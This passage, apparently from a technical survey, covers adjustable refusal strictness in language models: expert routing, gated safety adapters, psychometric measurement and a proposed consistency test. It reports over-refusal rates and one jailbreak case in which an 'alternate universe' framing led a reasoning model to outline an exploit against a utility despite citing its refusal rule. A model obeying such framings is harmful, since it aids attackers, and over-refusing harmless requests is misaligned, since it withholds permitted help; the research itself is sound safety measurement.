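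Leads of this size are plausible. If the router learned to give the general expert 99% of the weight on a harmless token, that expert's score would be about 5.7 higher than each safety expert's. The safety experts could then outscore the general expert at a setting of 1 only if $C$ were above about 8.5. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that routing depends on the router's learned scores as well as the bias.

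If less weight on the safety experts means less refusal, the settings would not be nested for such requests. The policy could still be sensible, since the model would become stricter on borderline requests and more willing to answer plainly harmless ones. Scores on tests of general knowledge, coding and mathematics hardly changed between settings of 0.25 and 1. The general expert may still have handled most of those questions at a setting of 1, or the safety experts may have kept the abilities of the sub-network they were copied from.

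### What the sweep of settings measured

Sun and colleagues tested six models at settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured safety on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and willingness to answer on XSTest. The resulting curve plots average safety against average willingness to answer, so it doesn't show which prompts the models answered differently as the setting changed.

The safety measure is also coarse. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and every response below 5 counted as safe. A response scores 4 if it contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfill the user's intent. The safety rate can therefore rise because harmful responses become less complete, even if the model doesn't refuse any more requests.

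The effect of changing the setting varied between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the safety rate on WildJailbreak from 90.8% to 93.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 70.4% to 86.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the non-refusal rate fell from 95.2% to 93.2% for the Llama-3 model and from 82.8% to 79.2% for the DeepSeek model. These averages don't show how many individual prompts changed in the opposite direction, from refused to answered. Of the 17.2% of harmless prompts that the DeepSeek model refused at 0.5, it could have answered anywhere from none to all at 0.8.

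The same setting also affected the models differently. At 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 82.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 96.4% before the change in architecture, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 94.0%, about the same as before.

### Partial refusals

On a set of difficult but harmless prompts, 9.7% of UpSafe°C's responses were partial refusals, compared with 2.2% for the original model and 1.0% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues do not state the base model or the setting for this comparison, but the setting was probably 0.5, which they used for their main results.

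If so, this is rare evidence that a middle setting produces many mixed responses. The fine-tuned version learned from the same data, so the data alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But without figures for other settings, we can't tell whether partial refusals are most common at middle settings or whether UpSafe°C produces them at every setting.

The partial-refusal label also covers both good and bad behavior. The judge's instructions define a partial refusal as any combination of refusing and complying, including a response that refuses and then answers anyway. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that all-or-nothing refusal works poorly for dual-use topics such as biology and cybersecurity, because a model can often answer safely at a high level. By that standard, a middle setting should produce some partial refusals.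 On harmless prompts, though, withholding part of the answer is still over-refusal.

One published example shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. Sun and colleagues asked a reasoning model to describe a software exploit against a utility company in an "alternate universe" without the usual rules. The model described an attack at a setting of 0.1 and refused at 1. At 0.5, it wrote in its reasoning that its policy required a refusal, then settled on explaining the exploit without actionable steps. Its response described a four-stage attack on a fictional control system, including how the attacker would profit, and ended with advice on prevention.

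Sun and colleagues consider this response non-actionable, and the invented details limit its practical use. But it still conflicts with the rule the model had just cited. The paper shows only one response at each setting, so other runs at 0.5 might have ended in a refusal.

### Inputs near a routing boundary

Soft routing averages several experts, while hard routing uses only the one with the highest score. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied how much the two can differ. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between the two highest router scores for input $x$, let $K$ be the number of experts, and let $T$ be the router's temperature, which divides the scores. Under soft routing, the combined weight of all the experts except the leader is at most

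$$(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta(x)/T}$$

When the gap between the top two experts' scores is several times larger than the temperature, soft and hard routing are almost the same. They differ noticeably only near a boundary, where two experts are nearly tied. Rastegar calls the share of inputs within a given distance of a tie the boundary mass. He shows that the difference in average error between soft and hard routing depends on this share, not on the temperature alone. The proof covers a simplified model that predicts a single number, not a language model with routers in several layers.

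The result helps explain the UpSafe°C dial, which moves the boundary between the general expert and the safety experts and changes the width of the zone where routing is mixed. At a setting of 0.5, the general expert and the best safety expert each get at least 10% of their combined weight when their scores are within about 1.1 of each other. At 0.25 or 0.75, their biased scores must be within about 0.5 of each other for each to get that share.

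Most of the mixed routing at a middle setting therefore comes from inputs near the router's decision boundary. A test set of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests may contain few of these, so average behavior could look stable across a sweep of settings even if responses to borderline requests change a great deal. A dense cluster of similar requests near the boundary could instead make the average change abruptly.

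A near tie in the router does not mean that refusal and compliance are equally likely. If both experts would lead to the same response, their weights hardly matter. For some requests, the rest of the model may also determine the decision so strongly that no routing in three layers changes it.

### Small disturbances can change the experts

A little random noise in the input can change which experts a standard router chooses. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) demonstrates this brittleness and develops two ways to reduce it. One method treats the router's scores as uncertain, draws several versions of them, and selects experts from the average. The other learns a separate temperature for each input and samples experts, with more randomness when the input is ambiguous.

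In tests on models from the Granite, Qwen and DeepSeek families, Li and Wicker's framework improved the stability of expert selection under noise by 38% and added less than 1% to the computation. It also reduced calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by up to 94%. A change of expert does not always change the response, so the 38% improvement doesn't mean that 38% fewer decisions would flip.

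The second method could even make repeated runs less consistent, because it chooses experts at random. Even if the model always picked the most likely token, it could respond to the same request in different ways.

In UpSafe°C, the effect of noise should depend on the setting. Near the ends of the dial, the top expert gets almost all the weight, so if two experts are tied for first, a tiny disturbance could replace nearly all of that layer's output. At 0.5, the tied experts share the weight about equally, so the same disturbance would barely change the output.

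But the middle of the dial is more sensitive to ties for second place. Suppose the safety experts score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at this setting, and the general expert also scores 0.5. The general expert gets 35% of the weight if the router selects it and none otherwise. Rounding differences between server batches could decide such a tie, even for identical requests.

### A separate strength for each request

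*CLEAR* (2026) uses a gate to set the strength of a safety adapter for each request. The adapter is a small set of changes, $\Delta W$, to the model's weights $W$. A gate reads the model's internal state for the prompt and returns a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, which scales the adapter:

$$W'=W+g(x)\,\Delta W$$

At $g=0$ the model is the original one, and at $g=1$ the adapter has its full effect. The gate computes its score once, before the response begins, and the model uses that score for every token and every adapted layer. A change in the score therefore can't make a response change course partway through. In UpSafe°C, by contrast, the routing can change from one token to the next.

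The made-up example below compares a gate with a uniform blend. The original model's log-odds of refusal are −1 for a harmful request and −4 for a harmless one, and the adapter adds 6 at full strength. The average strength is 0.5 in the last three columns.

| Request | Original model | Strength 0.5 for both | Gate: 0.9 harmful, 0.1 harmless | Mistaken gate: 0.1 harmful, 0.9 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
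| Harmful | 27% | 88% | 99% | 40% |
| Harmless | 2% | 27% | 3% | 80% |

A good gate moves the refusal probabilities for the harmful and harmless requests away from 50%. Two runs on the same request then disagree about 4% of the time on average, compared with 30% under the uniform blend. A gate that gets both requests wrong makes the model refuse the harmless one twice as often as the harmful one. Its mistakes would also be consistent across runs, so repeated sampling might not reveal them.

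The researchers trained the gate on harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on misleading ones, and trained the adapter only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. They compared the gated adapter with one that is always at full strength. The table shows the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded, refusal rates on XSTest, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | Refusal, unsafe prompts | Refusal, safe prompts | Mathematics |
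|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.3% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter always on | 0.0% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, gated adapter | 0.5% | 92.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 9.5% | 48.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter always on | 1.0% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, gated adapter | 0.0% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

On Llama, the gated adapter kept most of the full adapter's safety benefit and lost much less mathematical ability. These results support adjusting the adapter's strength for each request over applying it at full strength to every request. They don't show that a gate is better than a uniform intermediate strength such as 0.5, which would be the closer comparison for blending behaviors.

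Llama refused 88.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts without the adapter and 82.5% with it always on. If these rates came from single runs, the model must have stopped refusing at least 6% of the prompts when the adapter was added, and a dial between these two endpoints could not be nested. The rates are medians of three runs, so the 6% minimum is approximate. Some of the new responses may also have been safe redirections instead of harmful answers, since the training examples included safe redirections.

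On Gemma, the gated model refused 9.6% of the safe prompts, about twice as many as either the original or the always-on version. Middle strengths may cause more over-refusal than either extreme. But the gated and always-on adapters came from separate training runs, so the gated one may be stricter for that reason.

The gate separated unsafe prompts from safe ones more clearly in the largest model than in the smaller ones. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, its average score was only 0.07 to 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts, so on average it worked almost like a uniform blend. The difference was 0.24 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one rose from 78% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest.

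Even so, the gated adapter cut the attack success rate to 2% or less in all four Qwen models and barely changed their mathematics scores. In the smaller models, much of this selectivity probably came from the adapter having little effect on harmless requests, rather than from the gate turning it down. *CLEAR* notes that harmless prompts can still activate the adapter and that unsafe prompts with low scores can bypass it. The tests always used the most likely token, so they can't show how much responses would vary across repeated runs with random sampling.

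### Routing whole messages between models

A company can also keep its strict and permissive models separate and send each message to one of them. Suppose a router gives every message a fixed risk score and uses the strict model when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system stricter, and each message switches models at most once. The settings are nested if, for every message, the strict model is at least as likely to refuse as the permissive one.

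This arrangement adds no randomness beyond that of the two models. If one model refuses a message 1% of the time and the other 99% of the time, the system's refusal rate is either 1% or 99%, whereas choosing between the models by a fair coin toss would make it 50%. But the system can give a partial answer only if one of the two models would.

The risk score alone determines the order in which messages switch. *CLEAR* used PromptGuard, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, to route XSTest prompts, and PromptGuard marked nearly all of them as unsafe, including the harmless ones. *CLEAR* attributes this to a mismatch between what PromptGuard looks for and the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A threshold on such a score could produce nested settings and still send the wrong messages to the strict model.

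If the router scores each message in a conversation separately, the permissive model may answer a question and the strict model may then refuse a harmless follow-up because it contains an alarming word. Both decisions could be the same on every run and fit the threshold rule, but the user would still see an inconsistency that tests of single prompts would miss.

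## Psychometric studies of strictness and personality

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure traits with tests, can be used to test whether a middle setting produces a middle amount of one trait across different situations. Tests of 192 models suggest that refusal strictness is a real dimension on which models differ, but they don't show that changing one model's setting moves it along that dimension. Researchers who control a model's personality have set middle targets and found that average questionnaire scores can follow the setting closely, even though the same setting may have little or no effect in another context.

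### Placing models and requests on one scale

Item response theory was developed for exams, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Applied to refusal, its standard two-parameter formula gives the probability that model $m$ refuses request $j$:

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's strictness. The request's difficulty, $b_j$, is the strictness at which a model is equally likely to refuse or answer, and its discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply the probability of refusal changes around that point. Only strict models tend to refuse a request with high difficulty, such as a harmless question about firewalls.

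Suppose a request for an exploit has a difficulty of −1, a request for a scanner has a difficulty of 1, and both have a discrimination of 2. A model with a strictness of 0 then has an 88% chance of refusing the exploit request and a 12% chance of refusing the scanner request, so intermediate strictness doesn't mean refusing every request half the time.

The formula has the same form as the odds model of steering, with strictness in place of the steering coefficient. If all requests had the same discrimination, a stricter model's log-odds of refusal would be higher by the same amount on every request.

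Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that this simpler version fits poorly. They fitted the formula to 192 chat models, from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. Equal discriminations did better on seven of the eight under a criterion that penalizes extra fitted parameters more heavily, a result the researchers attribute to the size of the penalty.

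Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each model to each prompt, at temperature 0. A fitted refusal probability of 70% therefore means that about seven in ten models of a given strictness would refuse the prompt. Each of those models might make the same decision every time, so the fit can't show how often repeated runs of the same model would disagree.

### Three factors among 192 models

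The researchers estimated a separate score for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the correlations between scores. This analysis used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69%, and three 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
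| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

The first factor fits the pattern expected of a strictness scale. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' scores on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful, and its scores correlated with those two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse these harmless ones more often too. Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

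The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. Some statistical criteria favored two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" robust. The factors also correspond to the scoring methods in the table, so differences between judges could explain part of the separation between factors.

Models that are similarly strict can still make different decisions. The researchers found 41 pairs of models that a 40-prompt test could not distinguish on any benchmark. In a typical pair, the two models still received different scores on 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, because a typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts when the researchers collected its responses again.

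### Why one model's dial might follow another path

Factors that describe differences between models may not describe changes within one model. In a made-up example, three models refuse 20%, 50% and 80% of risky cybersecurity requests, and the same shares of risky biology requests. One factor explains all the differences between them, perhaps because each developer trained its model on both subjects together. A steering vector built from cybersecurity prompts could still raise the middle model's refusals from 50% to 80% in cybersecurity and leave them at 50% in biology.

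Discrimination has the same limitation. Turning a particular dial might barely change how a model answers a request that sharply separates strict models from lax ones, or might change the answer in the wrong direction.

The closest evidence about changes within a model comes from an experiment in which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should use maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every request, estimated strictness rose by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is assumed to be 1. An increase of that size would make an average model stricter than about 95% of the others.

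They then used a person-fit statistic, which measures how plausible a pattern of responses is for a model of the estimated strictness. A model scores poorly if it refuses requests most models answer but answers requests most models refuse. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 10% of models under normal conditions. It flagged 35% of runs when the instruction applied to every request, 90% when it applied to only one category of harm, and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase.

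General caution therefore often produced a pattern of answers like that of an ordinary stricter model, while selective caution usually didn't. But the test used only harmful requests, and a very cautious model may refuse nearly all of them, which leaves few surprising answers to detect. The test also compared results only with and without the instruction, so it doesn't show what happens at intermediate settings.

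### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes them better or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of danger, that unsafe requests give more on average, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a cutoff. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe ones, then

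$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, $c$, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals. The table shows how refusal rates change with the criterion when $d'$ is fixed at 2.

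| Criterion | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with a fallback for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

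The system prompts mainly moved the criterion ($c$). It averaged 0.55 under prompts that favored answering and 0.30 under prompts that favored refusal, and it was higher under the answering prompts for all 13 models. The largest reported difference in discriminability ($d'$) was between 2.46 and 2.25. Because $c$ is half of a sum, its shift should be doubled to 0.50 before comparing it with the 0.21 shift in $d'$. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.286 for the effect of prompt family on the criterion and 0.080 for its effect on discriminability.

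More explicit prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback, but $d'$ did not change significantly. Models differed from each other much more, with $d'$ ranging from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini figure is uncertain because the sample was small.

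The prompts had a modest practical effect. For a model with average discriminability, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

Steering may behave differently. For the Gemma-2-9B results described earlier, the formula gives a $d'$ of about 2.3 when the safety vector's coefficient is 10 and about 1.7 when it is 30. Raising the coefficient may therefore have made refusals less discriminating as well as more frequent, although with only 100 prompts in each group, the fall in $d'$ could be due to chance.

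Both measures use only the two refusal rates, so they can't show whether the stricter setting refuses every request that the looser one refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave each model the same requests under every prompt, so they could have counted the exceptions, but they report only group results.

The analysis also groups all responses other than outright refusals together. About a third of responses asked for clarification, and others gave limited, safe help. Prompts that favored clarification raised its share from 32% to 47%, and prompts that favored safe help raised its share from 2.8% to 6.8%. If a stricter prompt replaces harmful instructions with a clarifying question, neither $d'$ nor $c$ reflects the improvement. A human rater also agreed with the automated label on only 69% of 105 responses.

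### Personality sliders and the meaning of a middle score

Personality researchers usually measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, and researchers average the answers for each trait.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B along one trait at a time. The model wrote a short sentence in response to each of 44 questionnaire statements, and GPT-4 scored the sentences from 1 to 5. For the three traits shown, the average score rose steadily with the steering coefficient. The researchers left out settings that raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50%, so the results can't show whether a trait weakens again under stronger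 steering.

They also combined several sliders by training each new steering vector on internal states that earlier vectors had shifted, so that the vectors would interfere less. When they aimed for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, the extraversion score rose from 3.5 to 4.2, neuroticism rose from 2.9 to 4.1, and agreeableness fell from 4.0 to 2.6. Vectors trained separately reached only 3.6, 3.1 and 3.6, respectively, and damaged the text more.

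A model can get a middle average on a personality trait by answering moderately or by contradicting itself, and the average alone can't distinguish the two. A model that gives a neutral response to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet" scores 3 for extraversion. A model that strongly agrees with both also scores 3, because the second statement is scored in reverse. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models often agree with conflicting statements.

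### How closely FATE-5 reaches its targets

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tested whether a model reaches a specific level of each of five personality traits. The user sets a target from 0 to 100 for each trait, and a small network turns the targets into a soft prompt, a series of numerical inputs placed before the text. They trained this network on dialogues and two personality questionnaires, then trained an adapter to make the dialogue more natural.

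They evaluated the method on three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, using two other questionnaires. In one test, they varied one target from 0 to 100, kept the others at 50 and calculated the correlation between the target and the measured score. In another, they set 25 random profiles and calculated the root-mean-square error. In a separate dialogue test, judges read a conversation between two agents with different targets and chose which agent showed more of a trait. The table gives the range across the three models.

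| Method | Correlation with target | Questionnaire error | Correct choices in dialogue | Dialogue naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-5 | 0.98–0.99 | 8.9–12.4 | 73–76% | 39–45 |
| Scores written in the prompt | 0.65–0.93 | 18.0–25.4 | 51–65% | 39–54 |
| Steering vectors | 0.45–0.78 | 26.8–28.8 | 74–80% | 3–22 |

A method that always scored 50 would have an expected error of 28.9. FATE-5 is far more accurate than this baseline, while steering vectors are barely more accurate. A slider needs low error as well as a high correlation, and the table shows that a method can have one without the other. On Llama-3-8B, writing the scores in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.93 but an error of 20.7 points.

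FATE-5's training partly explains its success at middle targets. Cho and colleagues rounded each target to the nearest of five possible answers, so every target between about 38 and 62 became the neutral answer to every statement about that trait. A model that reproduced these answers perfectly on a five-point questionnaire would still have an error of 7.2 from rounding alone, not far below FATE-5's best result. The test questionnaires were new to the model, but they measure the same traits in a similar way.

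The dialogue test provides less evidence about middle targets because it only measures which agent shows more of a trait. An agent with a target of 50 could behave almost like one with a target of 80 and still rank correctly above an agent with a target of 10.

Neutral answers are also a poor guide to what moderate strictness should look like. A model that partly answered every request would withhold some of a harmless answer and give some of a dangerous one. A developer who wants moderate strictness usually wants to change which requests the model answers and which it refuses.

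### One slider in different contexts

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that steering a model's personality traits can work in one context and have no effect in another. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used its internal states to find a steering direction for each trait. To test extraversion, they gave the model five outgoing and five reserved statements and asked it to choose the five that described it best.

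With the most reliable vector, the model moved from reserved to outgoing choices without reversing. It moved in steps, which is inevitable with five discrete choices. But the steps came at unevenly spaced coefficients, so the middle of the slider's range may not produce an even mix of reserved and outgoing statements.

When the researchers added a description of an extroverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect at any coefficient they tested. The odds model from the theory section could explain this. If the description adds far more to the log-odds than steering can remove, every choice stays on the same side of its threshold. Stronger steering might have overcome the description, but the text became gibberish beyond the range tested.

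Steering also made little apparent difference to open-ended responses, such as describing a difficult decision or dealing with an unhappy customer. Frising and Balcells read these responses but didn't formally score them, so they could have missed subtle effects. Even so, a setting calibrated on a questionnaire may not express the same amount of a trait elsewhere.

### Whether questionnaire scores predict behavior

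These results raise the broader objection that a model's answers about itself may be a poor guide to what it does. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 questions about behaviors typical of language models, including over-refusal and unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, including guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests.

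Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts and had language models rate them all and 151 people rate a sample. The human and automated ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the average correlation between models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is imprecise, but the results don't support measuring strictness by asking a model how strict it is.

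The gap also appears when researchers steer a single model. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions such as anger and joy. They checked whether its open-ended writing showed the intended emotion and whether it chose that emotion in a multiple-choice question about how it felt.

| Layers steered and strength | Writing matches | Self-report matches | Fluency (1–5) |
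|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, 0.55 | 73% | 2% | 4.5 |
| All layers, 0.80 | 92% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Layers 16 and 17, 3 | 50% | 86% | 4.8 |
| Layers 16 and 17, 5 | 75% | 99% | 4.3 |

Both measures rose with strength, but the two methods would rank in opposite orders on them. The vectors also came from different training data, so the choice of layers may not be the only cause. In a separate personality test, fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly on measures of writing style and responses to realistic situations. FATE-5's results show a similar mismatch. Steering vectors barely affected questionnaire scores but made traits as recognizable in dialogue as FATE-5 did.

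Questionnaires may be useful if they ask about a specific behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward four tasks, then gave them the tasks in the same conversation. They calculated correlations within each model across 54 conditions (27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, each with two versions of the questionnaire). This is closer to studying a dial than comparing different models would be. The average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for giving in to social pressure and 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game. For Big Five questions about the same tasks, it was at most 0.07.

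These correlations could arise because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it acts consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the link remained for honesty and for implicit bias, the fourth task, but mostly disappeared for social pressure. Behavior under social pressure was not stable between conversations, so a questionnaire could not reliably predict it. In shared conversations, the link for implicit bias was the reverse of what would be expected, with stronger intentions to avoid bias accompanying more biased responses.

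Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire training in FATE-5, and the share of correct choices in dialogue fell from 75% to 51%, about chance. Training a model to describe itself accurately can therefore change its behavior, even if self-descriptions are unreliable in models without such training.

The objection applies less to the refusal studies by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and by Gupta and Tanwisuth, because both scored responses to actual requests. But a benchmark still only samples behavior, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test can reproduce a full benchmark's results without predicting safety in deployment.

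## How to test whether a setting is coherent

A developer can test a setting by sending the same requests to the model many times, at that setting and at several others, and checking whether the decisions fit a rule. Twenty runs per request at each setting are usually enough to distinguish an orderly policy from random decisions. Showing that decisions on one particular request shift in the wrong direction as the setting changes takes closer to a hundred. Most of the steps have precedents, but applying them together to settings that blend behaviors is a proposal.

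| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Mix clear and borderline requests, with several wordings of each | Established |
| Repeat every request at every setting | Established for single models, proposed for refusal dials |
| Use four labels and measure the judge's errors | Established separately, proposed together |
| Estimate how often two runs disagree | Established |
| Compare reversals and nesting violations with simulated noise | Proposed |
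| Compare the dial with both endpoints, a moving cutoff and a coin toss | Proposed |
| Calculate Guttman and Loevinger coefficients | Established for questionnaires, proposed for dials |
| Predict held-out decisions with fitted curves | Established for benchmarks, proposed for dials |
| Predict held-out decisions with a written rule | Proposed |
| Check conversations and mixed responses | Proposed |

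### Choosing requests and settings

The test set should include requests that both endpoints answer, requests that both refuse, and a larger group on which they differ. A short pilot can find this larger group, but the main test should use only new runs, because some requests look borderline in a pilot by chance. For example, a model with a 10% chance of refusing a request will refuse it at least twice in five runs about 8% of the time.

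Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *FlexGuard* when they built a benchmark for content moderation at three levels of strictness. They gave each item one of five severity ratings. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the four higher ratings, so every cutoff has enough items on both sides. Severity is hard to judge, and the language model that suggested the first labels agreed with the human annotators on only 69.9% of prompts. At least two people should therefore rate each request, without seeing the decisions of the model being tested.

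Each request also needs about four rewordings, and people should confirm that these keep its meaning. Anonto and colleagues grouped their paraphrases into clusters with a shared intent. If a tester later splits the data, all wordings of a request should stay in the same half, or the held-out half will contain near copies of requests from the other.

The settings should include both endpoints and some evenly spaced values, with more wherever decisions change quickly. Khan and colleagues tested steering coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. This is a sensible first pass but could miss a reversal between 5 and 10. When a feature never reached their target, they recorded its onset as above the highest coefficient instead of dropping it. Testers can treat request thresholds the same way, since a good test set will include requests that the model answers even at the strictest setting.

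A workable plan is to run each of 100 requests 20 times at each of nine settings, which produces 18,000 responses. Running four rewordings of each request five times per setting adds another 18,000. Larsen collected 70,080 responses from four small models, so the plan is realistic for models of that size.

### Running the model

The runs should use the same sampling temperature that users will get, since temperature 0 hides how close a decision was. Each run should start a new conversation, and the tester should shuffle the runs from all settings into one job instead of finishing one setting before starting the next.

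Zhang and colleagues repeated their refusal tests four to eight times per model at temperature 0, and their main measure, the gap between refusal rates, still varied by 0.01 to 0.06. A bootstrap can't detect this variation because it estimates uncertainty by resampling data from one job. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared results within a single job and reported the range across jobs as the smallest difference the test could detect.

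Hosted models can also change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model's scores on a truthfulness benchmark had changed on 33.6% of questions after two months, compared with about 2% expected from resampling. If a tester ran the lax settings in March and the strict ones in May, such a change would look like an effect of the dial.

Testing a model that reasons before it responds requires generating new reasoning on every run. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* generates several reasoning traces for each prompt and several responses from each trace, for up to 25 responses per prompt. This design can also show whether responses disagree because the reasoning differs or because responses vary even with the same reasoning.

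### Labels and judge error

Each response should get one of four labels: refusal, partial refusal, compliance or unusable text. Unusable text includes off-topic responses as well as garbled ones, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that relevance fell along with fluency as steering grew stronger. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used counted irrelevant responses and echoes of the request as refusals. In a steering test, that rule would make a model that produces unusable text appear to be refusing.

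A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading when one label dominates. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of responses, mostly because they agreed on refusals. When the Claude judge labeled a response a refusal, the Llama judge did too in 99% of cases. When the Claude judge chose partial refusal or compliance, the Llama judge agreed less than half the time. These labels matter most at a middle setting, so people should check a sample of responses with each label at each setting.

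Suppose the check shows that the judge labels a share $f$ of answers as refusals and a share $m$ of refusals as answers. If $q$ is the refusal rate according to the judge, an estimate of the true rate is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-f-m}$$

With $f=0.02$, $m=0.10$ and $q=0.50$, the true rate is about 0.55. Random judging errors also add to the measured disagreement between runs. If a judge mislabels 2% of responses at random, two runs will appear to disagree about 4% of the time on a request that the model always refuses.

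Judges can agree closely on labels that don't form a scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate online comments for signs of hate speech. The ratings agreed well on whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the five response options for that question were not in a consistent order of severity. A tester should likewise check that partial refusals tend to appear at settings between those that produce compliance and those that produce refusal. The nine models also differed in how readily they rated comments as hateful, so the same judge should label every setting.

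### How noise creates apparent reversals

*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example of how repeated runs can show differences that average scores don't. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, their results on a given question were fairly consistent between runs and differed more between questions. On the other, more of the variation came from repeated runs of the same question.

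If the model refuses a request $k$ times in $n$ runs, the estimated refusal probability is $k/n$. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.5$ this is about 0.11 with 20 runs and 0.05 with 100. Two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the best estimate of this is the share of pairs of runs that differ:

$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

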